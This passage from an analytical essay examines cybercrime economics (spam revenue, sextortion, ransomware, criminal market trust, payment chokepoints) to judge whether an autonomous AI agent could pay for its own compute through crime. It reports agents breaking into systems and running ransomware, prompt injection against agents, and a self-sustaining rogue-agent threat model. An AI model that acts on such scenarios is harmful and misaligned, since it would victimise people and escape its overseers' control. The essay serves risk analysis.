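At a margin of 16.3%, an agent would need sales of about $1,030 a week to earn $168, the weekly cost of running M2.5 continuously at MiniMax's advertised rate. It could save some money by doing the staff's work itself, but administration, which includes salaries, took only 2.5% of revenue and customer service another 1.6%. Eliminating both would have raised the margin to about 20%, before paying for the model. Most of the money went to advertisers, suppliers and payment companies, and an agent would also have to pay them unless it could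 do their jobs.

### Payments on the blockchain

Email extortion has fewer expenses because there is nothing to make or deliver. In a sextortion scam, the sender claims to have compromising pictures of the recipient and threatens to send them to friends and family. The pictures usually don't exist. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) examined 4.3 million of these messages, which demanded payment in bitcoin, and traced the payments.

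The messages contained 12,533 different bitcoin addresses, but only 245 had received any bitcoin. To find more addresses belonging to the same people, the researchers used a standard method called clustering. If bitcoin from two addresses is spent in one transaction, the same person probably holds the keys to both. Repeating this inference can link hundreds of addresses to one owner.

Clustering addresses can also greatly overstate income. The researchers tried to exclude transactions in which several people combine their payments, but two of the clusters they found had each received more than $2.1 billion. One belonged to a cryptocurrency exchange and the other probably did too, so most of their income had nothing to do with sextortion. Including both clusters would have raised the estimate from about $1 million to more than $4 billion, so the researchers dropped them and kept only the addresses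 that had appeared in the messages.

The researchers then discarded transfers between the spammers' own addresses and kept only payments close to the amounts that the messages demanded. This left 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1,352,266 in total, or an average of about $576. A stricter filter reduced the total to $1,300,620. They describe this range as a lower bound because they had only messages caught by one company's spam filter. But some of the payments might have come from other scams that used the same addresses, so the true total for this set could be slightly lower.

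Paquet-Clouston and colleagues' profit estimate of about $1.2 million is less certain, because nobody knows what the spammers paid to send the messages. They assumed the spammers rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, or $110,000 in all, and left out the cost of writing the messages and cashing out. They took the price from the Cutwail study but described it as buying 100 million messages a month, when the original offer was for 100 million a day. The total number of messages is unknown, so the spammers could have paid much more or much less.

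Addresses linked to a single entity received 88.3% of the money. One gang may have run most of the business, but the researchers suggest that the botnet's owners instead handled payments for several spammers who rented it. If so, quite a few people may have shared the average monthly revenue of $123,000.

Ransomware brings in far more. Its operators lock a victim's files, steal them, or both, and demand payment. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025. Only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share the company had recorded.

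Extortion revenue barely changed between 2024 and 2025, comparing Chainalysis's first estimate for each year. The first estimate for 2025 is 8% below the current 2024 figure of $892 million, but Chainalysis initially put 2024 at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 figure to rise in the same way, to about $900 million. The number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50%, so average revenue per claimed attack fell by about a third. That figure is rough because some gangs exaggerate, but extortion appears to have become more crowded without earning more overall.

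Attackers who did get paid received more. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the 2025 median payment at nearly $60,000, up 368% in a year. Seeking larger ransoms takes more work on each target. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, warns senior partners at law firms that several groups are studying them individually and telephoning them. It predicts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 largest American law firms before it ends.

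Blockchain totals generally understate what criminals received. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, explains that the firms compiling them report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss a significant amount of crime. The totals can still overstate what criminals could spend. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, by Chainalysis, notes that companies issuing stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, often freeze funds when they learn that criminals hold them. Ransomware groups must also pay developers, hackers and other partners, and the blockchain total combines all their shares.

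### When losses pass for income

Some of the most impressive figures for criminal income are really estimates of harm. Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis (2018), in *Business Model of a Botnet*, compare four ways of making money from hijacked computers. They conclude that running costs are tiny compared with revenue and that somebody could set up a profitable botnet business within days. The revenue figures come from four earlier cases:

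| Activity | Monthly revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks for hire, which overload a website with traffic | $26,000 | Revenue of an attack service |
| Spam | $300,000 | An estimate of $3.5 million a year |
| Bank fraud | $18.8 million | $47 million stolen over two and a half months |
| Click fraud | Under $25 million | Advertisers' losses of $900,000 a day |

In click fraud, software imitates people clicking on online advertisements, and advertisers pay for the fake clicks. In this case the fraud cost advertisers $900,000 a day, or $27 million over 30 days. The table appears to use a slightly reduced version of that sum as the botnet operator's revenue. But advertisers pay an advertising company, which keeps a share and passes the rest to whoever runs the website where the advertisement appeared, and the botnet operator may be further down the chain still. The operator therefore earned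 only a fraction of the losses, possibly a small one, and the paper doesn't include the information needed to estimate it.

The cost estimates are no more reliable. Putman and colleagues assume that the people who handle the money charge 3% of revenue. For click fraud, that is $750,000, about 97% of all the costs they count. They then say that the money handlers seem to be the real winners, but this follows almost entirely from the assumed percentage and the inflated revenue. The pharmacy business in the leaked accounts paid 13.2% for payment processing, even though its customers bought willingly.

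The bank-fraud figure has a related weakness, because the revenue it gives for a typical operation is the monthly average from an unusually large theft. Thieves who empty bank accounts also need other people to receive and pass on the money, and banks sometimes stop or reverse the transfers. A handling fee of 3% seems very low for this work.

Putman and colleagues' estimate of spam revenue matches the annual total that the Storm team extrapolated from 28 sales, but it omits that team's caveats. The Storm team halved the total to allow for the pharmacy's share and called the remaining calculation murky. Putman and colleagues count the whole amount as the botnet operator's revenue and arrive at a profit of 96%.

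Attacks for hire are the least profitable of the four activities and have the most believable numbers. On monthly revenue of $26,000, the paper estimates a profit of between $19,300 and $20,000, before accounting for the operator's time. Elsewhere, Putman and colleagues value a year's maintenance of one kind of botnet at $62,000, or about $5,200 a month, based on what a developer could earn in an ordinary job. Subtracting that would leave around $14,000 to $15,000 a month. That is still a good income, but the service carried out some 800,000 attacks in a year, so its profit is a poor guide to what a small or new one would make.

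The same distinction applies to the FBI's annual reports on internet crime, which add up the losses that victims report. These totals help show how serious a type of fraud is, but they don't measure what the fraudsters earned. A company hit by ransomware may lose far more from weeks of disruption than from the ransom, and none of that extra loss reaches the criminals. Banks also recover some stolen money before anyone can withdraw it. But many victims never file a complaint, so for some crimes the reported losses could be smaller than the offenders' takings.

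### Who gets the money

In the late 2000s, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that open criminal markets look much richer than they are. Earlier studies had counted the stolen card numbers and passwords advertised in public chat channels and multiplied them by what each might be worth. But posting an advertisement costs almost nothing, and the goods may be worthless or not exist.

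Low prices should also raise suspicion. A seller who could easily empty a bank account containing thousands of dollars would do so rather than sell the password for a few dollars, so either the money is very hard to get out or the password doesn't work. Buyers who can't tell good passwords from bad will pay only an average price, which gives sellers with good ones little reason to stay. Economists call this a lemon market. It leaves largely beginners and cheats trading with each other in the open markets.

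Florêncio and Herley also argued more generally that crimes requiring little skill, such as basic phishing, eventually earn the average criminal no more than other work would, however large the total takings. They compared phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. New boats keep arriving as long as their owners can earn more there than elsewhere, and each one leaves less for the others.

Some criminals do make fortunes. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports, from Chainalysis's figures, that thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and that North Korea was responsible for about 59% of it. This is compatible with Florêncio and Herley's claim that skilled criminals did well by working in closed groups with people they trusted, and that it was a mistake to assume everyone else did too. The disagreement is about whether a newcomer would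 end up among the skilled criminals or among everyone else.

The pharmacy ledgers are the best evidence on that point because they record what each advertiser earned. Advertisers, known as affiliates, received a commission on every sale they brought in, usually 30% to 40%. Most earned very little. At the two businesses that anyone could join, the median affiliate earned $292 and $428 a year. At the third, which admitted spammers by invitation only, the median was $3,320. McCoy and colleagues based these figures on each affiliate's best four consecutive quarters, and affiliates still had to pay for their own botnets, servers and address lists.

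Five affiliates each made more than $1 million in twelve months, and about a dozen made over $500,000. The top 10% of affiliates brought in between 75% and 90% of revenue, depending on the business. The biggest earner made $4.6 million, apparently from web advertising rather than spam.

Starting early mattered a good deal. Affiliates who joined the two sister businesses in 2009 or later brought in less than 10% of all revenue up to April 2010. They had less time to sell, but the 16 months from January 2009 to April 2010 produced about half of all revenue, so they brought in at most about a fifth of the revenue in that time.

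These records are more than 15 years old, and the sums would be different today. Better spam filters have probably made the old business harder, while language models have made convincing messages easier to write. The skew in earnings seems more likely to have lasted than any particular amount. Sextortion payments and cryptocurrency thefts are skewed too, although the leading group in the thefts is a state with resources that no independent newcomer has.

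### What a newcomer could expect

On this evidence, a successful illegal business could take in millions of dollars a year and keep perhaps 10% to 20% of that as profit. A typical participant made between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars before expenses, and a newcomer without contacts would probably start near the lower end of that range.

Renting a botnet from established criminals would not necessarily help. Based on the Storm figures, a million spam messages produced about $7.86 in sales, of which a spammer on a 40% commission would have received $3.14. The bulk rental price in the Cutwail study works out to about $3.33 per million messages. These figures come from different botnets two years apart, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but it is roughly what one would expect from competition. If spammers could earn much more than the rent, more people would want to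 rent botnets, and the owners could raise their prices and take most of the profit.

Cheap AI labour could make this worse for any one agent. If many agents can do the same work, its price will tend to fall until it barely covers the cost of running them. An agent might then break even but could not afford to replace lost copies.

The skew in earnings also makes averages misleading. In a typical week, active affiliates of the two open businesses averaged around $2,000 each in sales, which would earn them $600 to $800 in commission. That is about four times the $168 weekly cost of running M2.5 at the advertised rate. An agent with an equal chance of being any of those affiliates would therefore easily meet the break-even condition, at least before paying for advertising. But the median affiliate of the larger open business made $292 in a year, enough to run M2.5 for only about 12 days.

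Running many copies would help if success were mostly a matter of luck, because one very successful copy could support many failures. McCoy and colleagues think it was not, and that the top affiliates were the most established and experienced. Copies of a single model would all start with the same abilities and the same lack of contacts, so if one could not earn enough, the others would probably fail for the same reasons.

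## Trust and human labour in illicit markets

Contacts matter so much in crime partly because it is hard to trade with strangers when everyone is breaking the law. Someone who buys stolen passwords that don't work can't demand a refund, complain to their bank or sue, as a company could if it paid for a server and never got it. The buyer probably doesn't know who the seller is, either.

Criminal markets have developed substitutes for the courts. Many publish ratings from earlier buyers, so that sellers have a reputation to lose. Some vet people or admit only those whom a member invites. Many also offer escrow, in which the marketplace holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, though this requires everyone to trust the marketplace. Newcomers benefit least from these arrangements, since they have no ratings and nobody to vouch for them.

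### A market for lemons

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argue that open criminal markets are lemon markets. The model comes from the economist George Akerlof, who used the example of second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Herley and Florêncio based their claim on public chat channels, which had almost no protection against cheating. Payments were irreversible, and a seller accused of cheating could simply change nicknames.

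Suppose that the quality $q$ of the goods varies evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above $q$, and buyers will pay up to $3q/2$. Every item is worth more to a buyer than to its seller, so everything would sell if buyers could see the quality. If they can't, all items must sell at a single price $p$. Only sellers whose goods are worth less than $p$ will offer them, so the average quality on offer is $p/2$. To a buyer, an item of that quality is worth

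$$\frac{3}{2}\times\frac{p}{2}=\frac{3}{4}p$$

which is less than the price. The same is true at any price, so nobody buys anything.

Real markets rarely collapse so completely, and Herley and Florêncio treat cheating as a tax on every purchase. They give an example using stolen card numbers. Assume that banks stop 90% of the fraud on a card that could otherwise yield $350, which leaves $35 for the buyer. Cards sell for $3.50, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If $r$ is the share of cards that are worthless, then

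$$35(1-r)=7$$

and $r$ is 0.8. Of every $3,500 that buyers spend, $2,800 would go to cheats.

The 80% figure is only an illustration, because none of the studies behind it had confirmed a single completed sale. It also depends heavily on how much fraud banks are assumed to stop. If banks stopped 96% of the fraud, a card would be worth $14 and the share of worthless cards would fall to half. At 98%, a card would be worth $7 and there would be no cheating. Low prices therefore can't show how common cheating was, because good fraud detection would also produce them.

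There was more direct evidence of dishonesty. In one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that all genuine card numbers pass. The channel's commands for checking whether a card was valid seem to have been a way for its administrator to steal the numbers. Some phishing kits contained hidden code that sent victims' details to the kit's author as well as to the buyer. Researchers who studied the channel suggested that the authorities could wreck the market by offering worthless goods. Herley and Florêncio replied that the criminals were already offering worthless goods to each other.

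In Herley and Florêncio's account, closed groups avoided the tax by dealing repeatedly with the same partners. The open channels attracted beginners, cheats, people looking for such partners, and people with stolen goods they could not turn into money themselves.

### What anonymous markets sold

The anonymous marketplaces that appeared from 2011 onwards fit the lemons argument less well. They had escrow, reviews and administrators who enforced rules, and people bought a great deal from them. *Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) counted more than 564,000 transactions in digital and miscellaneous goods across eight of these markets. Van Wegberg told the Dutch trade publication Computable that the sellers were generally experienced professionals who offered refunds and customer support.

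A later study, *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), found that sellers' profiles explained sales of cybercrime products better than product features did. That makes sense if buyers can't judge the goods and so judge the seller instead. The problem Herley and Florêncio described seems to have persisted, but reputation made it manageable for established sellers.

The main purpose of the 2018 study was to find out how much of a cybercrime business somebody could buy ready-made. The researchers listed 13 components that profitable cybercrimes use, such as malware, hosting and cash-out. They then trained software on 1,500 hand-labelled listings and used it to sort about 44,000 listings from 2011 to 2017. To estimate revenue, they treated each piece of buyer feedback as one sale at the price shown at the time.

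| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites and proxies | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits, malicious apps and remote-access tools | 364 | $46,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |

Cash-out accounted for 93% of the revenue, though the label somewhat overstates what was sold. Most of the popular listings in this category were for card details, and the largest group consisted of computer-generated numbers that no bank had issued. Everything else together earned about $610,000 in six years. The researchers found no listings for three components: customer support, malicious JavaScript, and code that alters a bank's website in the victim's browser.

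Van Wegberg and colleagues compare sales of all the components in 2016, around $2 million, with that year's ransomware revenue, which the FBI put at over $1 billion. If newcomers could have assembled a ransomware business from components, the money should have attracted many of them, and component sales should have grown quickly. Sales grew steadily but did not surge, so the researchers inferred that some critical components were still hard to buy.

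Gangs may also have bought their parts elsewhere. The study left out private forums, and these marketplaces were a poor fit for subscriptions and for sellers who did not work in English. The very low figure for hosting in particular may reflect where hosting companies advertise more than how much they sell. The study also missed some sales, as it estimated all trade on AlphaBay, the largest of the eight markets, at $223 million, about half of what American prosecutors reported. But even if the revenue from components were doubled, it would still be tiny compared with ransomware revenue. The age of the data is a bigger concern, because all eight markets had closed by the end of 2017.

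Since then, the markets have become less stable. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports that their average lifespan shortened again in 2025 and that mistrust among users is widespread. Exit scams, in which administrators close a market and disappear with users' money, remain common. Smaller platforms have become more popular, partly because their administrators can vet members, and some forum users have moved to invitation-only spaces. Personal contacts may keep their value after a market closes, even if ratings lose theirs. When a forum collapses, a successor usually appears within weeks, sometimes with the same core members.

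### The work behind the services

Customer support was missing from the markets, but somebody has to provide it. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020), studied the people who keep criminal services running. They held eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. They also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat channels, and studied a family of banking malware and the forums themselves as two further cases.

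The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance. A large booter may need dozens of servers, and somebody has to rent them, configure them and move everything when a hosting company closes the account. Customers complain when payments fail or they can't work out how to use the service, and they soon leave if it keeps going down. Few competent people were willing to manage the servers. Forum moderators read hundreds of posts and complaints, often unpaid or for around $20 a month.

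The work also earned little respect from other hackers, who tended to notice it only when something broke. Some people were at first drawn to the job partly because it was easy. One operator liked being able to make money while smoking cannabis. But boredom built up, and people quit. One interviewee had lost all motivation after almost a year, and a user of a chat channel wrote: "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". When a booter lost the person who managed its servers, its reputation could collapse quickly.

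The interviewees had all answered requests posted on booter websites and chat channels, so they may not be typical, and the study can't show how often boredom ends a service. Its account of the work is more convincing, because the forum posts describe the same chores. Collier and colleagues think most groups had not automated this work because they lacked the technical skill. Another obstacle was that they relied on lawful companies, which kept shutting them down.

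### What criminals use AI for

Automating such chores has become much easier since 2020. But in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report that AI had changed the criminal underground surprisingly little. They used a later version of the same archive, with more than 100 million posts. AI had made the most difference in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots, search manipulation and some romance scams. Skilled criminals used it as an ordinary programming aid. Beginners got little from coding assistants, because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted and they valued other hackers' company as much as their teaching.

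Forum posts are a good source on small-time criminals but probably miss the most capable groups, who have little reason to discuss their methods in public. Anthropic can see what some of its users ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most users wanted help preparing an attack and did not rely on the model to carry it out.

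That may be changing. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the sample isn't representative because Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it could describe in detail. The rating measures how worrying an account's use of AI was, not whether the attacks made money.

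TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) gives a higher estimate of adoption. TRM Labs sells software for investigating cryptocurrency crime, so it benefits if customers think the threat is growing. Its index rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, with scams well ahead of other crimes and the drug trade far behind. The index combines how common AI is, how many stages of a crime it reaches and how advanced its use is, so a score of 54 does not mean that 54% of crimes involve AI. Some of the scores are expert judgements.

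Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. The closest thing to an exception in Anthropic's data is a spying campaign disclosed in November 2025. Claude carried out many stages of the attacks and made decisions along the way, but human attackers had built the system around the model and set it to work. Europol describes a similar division of labour in fraud, where voice bots screen large numbers of potential victims and pass the promising ones to human operators. It calls AI agents "a developing driver for crime", but expects criminals' use of them to raise the threat from fraud to unprecedented levels. The report containing that forecast also urges more investment in police technology and better access to data.

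### An agent without a reputation

An agent acting alone would have an advantage in maintenance work. It doesn't get bored, and lawful companies already use language models to answer customers. The savings might be modest, though, because the people who do this work are paid little or, often, nothing. A moderator's $20 a month would buy about 20 hours of M2.5 at MiniMax's advertised rate, enough to read a great many posts.

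Hughes and colleagues doubt that even highly automated crime would eliminate human labour. They expect improvised tools to keep failing, police and technology companies to adapt, and rival criminals to fight over the same machines and customers. They also write that scenarios in which AI systems break out and seize resources seem like science fiction. That view looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident does less to weaken their economic argument, because those agents were not trying to run a business.

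An agent would do worse as a buyer. If a share $r$ of purchases are worthless, the average cost of getting one that works is the price divided by $1-r$. At the 80% rate in Herley and Florêncio's example, something priced at $100 would cost $500 on average. If the sellers were independent, an agent with $500 could try five times and still have about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of ending up with nothing. Escrow and ratings should make the rate much lower on a well-run market. But a newcomer is likely to start in the most open markets, where cheating is probably worst, and may not have enough money to learn from many mistakes.

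Sellers could also exploit weaknesses that human buyers don't have. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Hughes and colleagues mention reports of people using this technique to get data or free services from companies' chatbots. Anthropic's staff, who were only playing, talked Claudius into giving them discounts. A trick that worked on one copy of an agent would probably work on the others, so one dishonest seller could rob many of them. There appear to be no published tests of agents buying from criminals, and newer models may be considerably harder to fool.

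An agent selling on illicit markets would have to earn its ratings like any other seller, and some customers would distrust it for being an AI. TRM Labs found that buyers on drug markets warn each other about sites that look AI-generated, which they take as a sign of poor security. Some buyers also say that photographs no longer prove that a seller has the goods, after one seller posted AI-generated pictures that did not match what customers received. Easily made fakes worsen the lemons problem for everyone, especially sellers with no track record, who have little else to offer as proof. Scams are different because victims often don't realise that AI is involved, and the scammer doesn't need a reputation among other criminals.

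Some jobs also require a body or a legal identity. Europol describes fraud networks whose associates travel abroad to buy SIM cards in bulk and carry them to the places that house the equipment. In October 2025, police arrested seven people whose operation had used 40,000 cards. Large scam compounds still depend on trafficked workers. TRM Labs thinks the human networks that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money are a tighter bottleneck than moving the cryptocurrency. An agent could try to hire people for such work, but anyone holding its money or documents could keep them, and the agent could not go to court to recover them.

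In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack. According to TRM Labs, an AI agent stole credentials, spread through the victim's systems and encrypted files with nobody directing the technical work. But the operation had no reliable way for the victim to pay.

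## Payments and where they can be blocked

Most extortionists arrange a way for victims to pay, but the money can still be blocked before it pays for a server. A payment from a customer or victim usually passes through several companies before it reaches the criminal, and any of them can refuse it. The criminal then has to find a supplier willing to accept the money.

### Who can refuse a card payment

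Buying something online with a card involves at least five parties. The customer gives a card number to the merchant. The merchant passes it to the acquiring bank, which receives money on the merchant's behalf. The acquiring bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which supplied the customer's card. If the issuing bank approves the request, the money is transferred in a day or so. Many merchants also use a payment processor to handle these steps.

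The issuing bank can decline the payment, the acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, and the network can fine a bank or expel it. Acquiring banks have particular reason to be careful, because they have to cover the refunds if customers dispute their charges after a merchant has disappeared. According to McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, a low-risk shop might pay less than 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more. (Damon McCoy also led the study of the leaked pharmacy ledgers.)

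Holdbacks of 10%, like those the pharmacies faced, would be a serious problem for an agent with no savings. Suppose an agent ran a business like the smaller pharmacy in the ledgers, just large enough to cover M2.5's advertised running cost of $168 a week. It would earn that from $1,030 in weekly sales, but the payment company would withhold $103, leaving $65 to run the model. If the company released each sum after 180 days, the agent would need about $2,650 in savings to last until the first one arrived. The agent could lose the same amount if the bank closed its account.

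### Test purchases from spammers

In 2010, the spam business could be attacked in many ways, such as filtering emails, blacklisting websites and shutting down servers, but nobody had measured which part of it was hardest to replace. To find out, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the whole path from an email to a delivered parcel in *Click Trajectories*.

The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and worked out which ones belonged together. They identified 45 businesses selling medicines and herbal products, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and then bought products from them. The medicines they bought were all non-prescription, they already had licences for the software, and they spent no more than $277 at any one business. They used a different prepaid Visa card for every purchase, and the card issuer gave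 them its records, which identified the merchant's bank.

The team tried to buy 120 items. Banks authorised 76 of the payments and completed 56, and 49 of those orders arrived. The 76 authorised payments went through 13 banks. To estimate each bank's share of the whole trade, the team assumed that all of a business's websites used the same bank, and weighted each site by the amount of spam advertising it. By this estimate, three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places them in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

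The 95% is a share of advertising, so a business that sent a lot of spam but sold very little would count for more than it should. It also covers only Visa payments for three types of product. The team found only two exceptions to its assumption about websites among its purchases. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the finding that very few banks were involved.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated but much easier to replace. A single company had registered almost 40% of the web domains in the spam, but a new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But getting a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and the team could not find anyone who would provide one in less than five days.

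Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many of the businesses stayed with the same bank. Others switched, but the team found only one bank that was new to them. This is good evidence that few banks would take such customers, though it also shows that a business could lose its bank and carry on. Virus Bulletin warned at the time that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

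The researchers doubted that pressuring the three banks would achieve much, because it would be slow and selling these goods might be legal where the banks were. They suggested that American issuing banks could instead refuse to pay any bank on a blacklist, which investigators would keep up to date by making test purchases. Investigators could add a bank to the list faster than a merchant could find a new bank. American issuers had already stopped paying for some kinds of online gambling in a similar way.

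### When brands complained

Something close to this soon happened, although the pressure fell on the merchants' banks. In 2011, Visa announced larger fines and tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies. Owners of well-known brands also began making test purchases and reporting them to the card network, which identified the merchant's bank and told it to act or face a penalty.

McCoy's team was already making its own purchases, and over about two years it tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of counterfeit software. Payments for the 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The team also obtained data on about 170 of the brands' complaints. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

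The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy from the same business again after one of its accounts had disappeared.

| Result of later purchases | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

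Complaints clearly led these businesses to lose their banks, but had much less effect on whether the businesses could take payments at all. The small difference in the last row comes entirely from software. Purchases stopped working for 6 of 16 software accounts after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For pharmacies, the share was lower after a complaint, at 13% compared with 18%.

These figures probably understate the effect of repeated complaints, because the table counts accounts rather than businesses. A business that lost four accounts in a row and then closed would appear as three moves and one closure. The comparison with accounts that had no complaints is also imperfect, since some may have closed because of Visa's new rules.

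McCoy and colleagues found better evidence on software in the sellers' own messages. One large manufacturer had complained about every business selling counterfeit software, and then about each new account they opened. In late November 2011, one of the businesses told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum user soon reported that all the others had closed too, but at least two had kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products, which left it with no grounds for complaint. The complaints were also not the only cause of the closures, because a Latvian bank that handled some of these sales had collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

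The pharmacies survived, but their business suffered. Some began demanding identity documents or prescriptions to keep out test purchasers, which also put off real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Other pharmacies misdescribed their business to their banks, which gave the banks grounds to close the accounts once they found out. A business forced to change banks could also lose the money its old bank was holding back, in many cases more than a million dollars, while a test purchase cost only a few tens of dollars.

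A large pharmacy could absorb a loss like that, but an agent earning a few hundred dollars a week probably could not. The agent would also struggle to open a replacement account, because banks normally investigate merchants before accepting them. Even if it passed the identity check that AISI's models failed, it would probably need a history of high sales and few disputes.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

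Booters relied heavily on PayPal, which could act more directly than a card network because it held the accounts itself and could close them without persuading a foreign bank to do so. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, examined an attempt to undermine booters' payments and concluded that it could limit what their operators could do and make accepting money riskier for them.

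That is a smaller effect than the closures among software sellers, but it fits what booter operators later told Collier and colleagues about complaints over failed payments. Blocking payments can weaken a service even if it does not close it.

Both the card and PayPal interventions were more effective because customers could easily shop elsewhere. Someone looking for cheap software will not put up with much inconvenience, and McCoy and colleagues found that software sellers who tried to switch to PayPal or bitcoin did badly. A ransomware victim has a much stronger reason to learn how to use cryptocurrency.

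### Who can refuse cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin has no bank at its centre. Thousands of computers hold copies of its blockchain and agree on which payments to add, and none of them can cancel a payment afterwards.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an agent's use of cryptocurrency removes the chokepoint that banks provide. Governments require banks to know their customers, and banks can freeze accounts and halt transfers. Marino and Juels write that such controls are not viable on a blockchain by design, but they list some important exceptions. Companies can still intervene where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, where a wallet company holds its customers' keys, and where a coin has an issuer.

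| Stage | Who can refuse a card payment | Who can refuse a cryptocurrency payment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or victim pays | Issuing bank | Exchange that sells them the coins |
| Payment travels | Card network | Usually nobody for bitcoin; the issuer for a stablecoin |
| Criminal receives it | Acquiring bank or payment processor | Exchange or wallet company holding the criminal's account |
| Criminal pays a bill | Supplier and its bank | Supplier |

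Irreversible payments also endanger the agent making them. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 after the attacker secretly gave it a command. A bank might have questioned either payment or tried to recover the money. One such mistake could easily bankrupt an agent that lives on its earnings.

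The public ledger helps investigators because an exchange that checks identities can often supply the name behind an address. The exchange can also refuse a deposit that tracing firms have linked to a crime.

Exchanges don't always do this well. Binance, the largest, pleaded guilty in 2023 to operating without basic safeguards against money laundering and promised to change. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that it continued to profit from hundreds of millions of dollars in crime-linked transactions after the plea. Binance published a report, based partly on data from Chainalysis, showing a steep fall in illicit funds on its platform. According to ICIJ, Chainalysis then said the report had left out some categories of crime, including thefts by hackers. Measurements of illicit flows can vary enormously depending on which crimes they include, so a fall in the total may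 not mean that exchanges have become stricter.

Stablecoin issuers can act faster than exchanges because they don't have to wait for a deposit. Tether and Circle issue the two best-known dollar stablecoins, USDT and USDC, and each can freeze its own coins at any address. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses after the US government shared information about them. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports that Tether had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by then.

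The Office of Foreign Assets Control, the American agency that worked with Tether on this, also administers sanctions. When it adds an exchange or an address to its list, American companies may no longer deal with it, and many foreign companies stop too so they can keep doing business in the United States. Sanctioned exchanges and addresses can still function, however. Bitcoin News' *Elliptic Uncloaks $60B in Illicit Garantex Transactions, Aiding US Takedown* reports that Garantex, a Russian exchange, kept operating under sanctions until the US Secret Service dismantled it with help from the tracing firm Elliptic.

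The authorities froze $26 million in that operation, about 0.04% of the $60 billion in illicit transactions that Elliptic had found. That percentage understates what the operation achieved, because the $60 billion passed through the exchange over a long period and may include the same money several times. Most of it would have left before the police arrived. Payments through a sanctioned exchange can also count as illicit even if they would be lawful elsewhere. The operation's main achievement was closing the exchange, which the amount frozen does not measure.

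Theft figures are easier to interpret because there is a definite sum to recover. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, cites estimates from two security firms that between 8.3% and 13.2% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 was later recovered or frozen, which would leave roughly 90% with the thieves. Chainalysis put the total stolen that year at $3.4 billion, so the amount recovered or frozen would be about $280 million to $450 million.

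### Councils that can move coins

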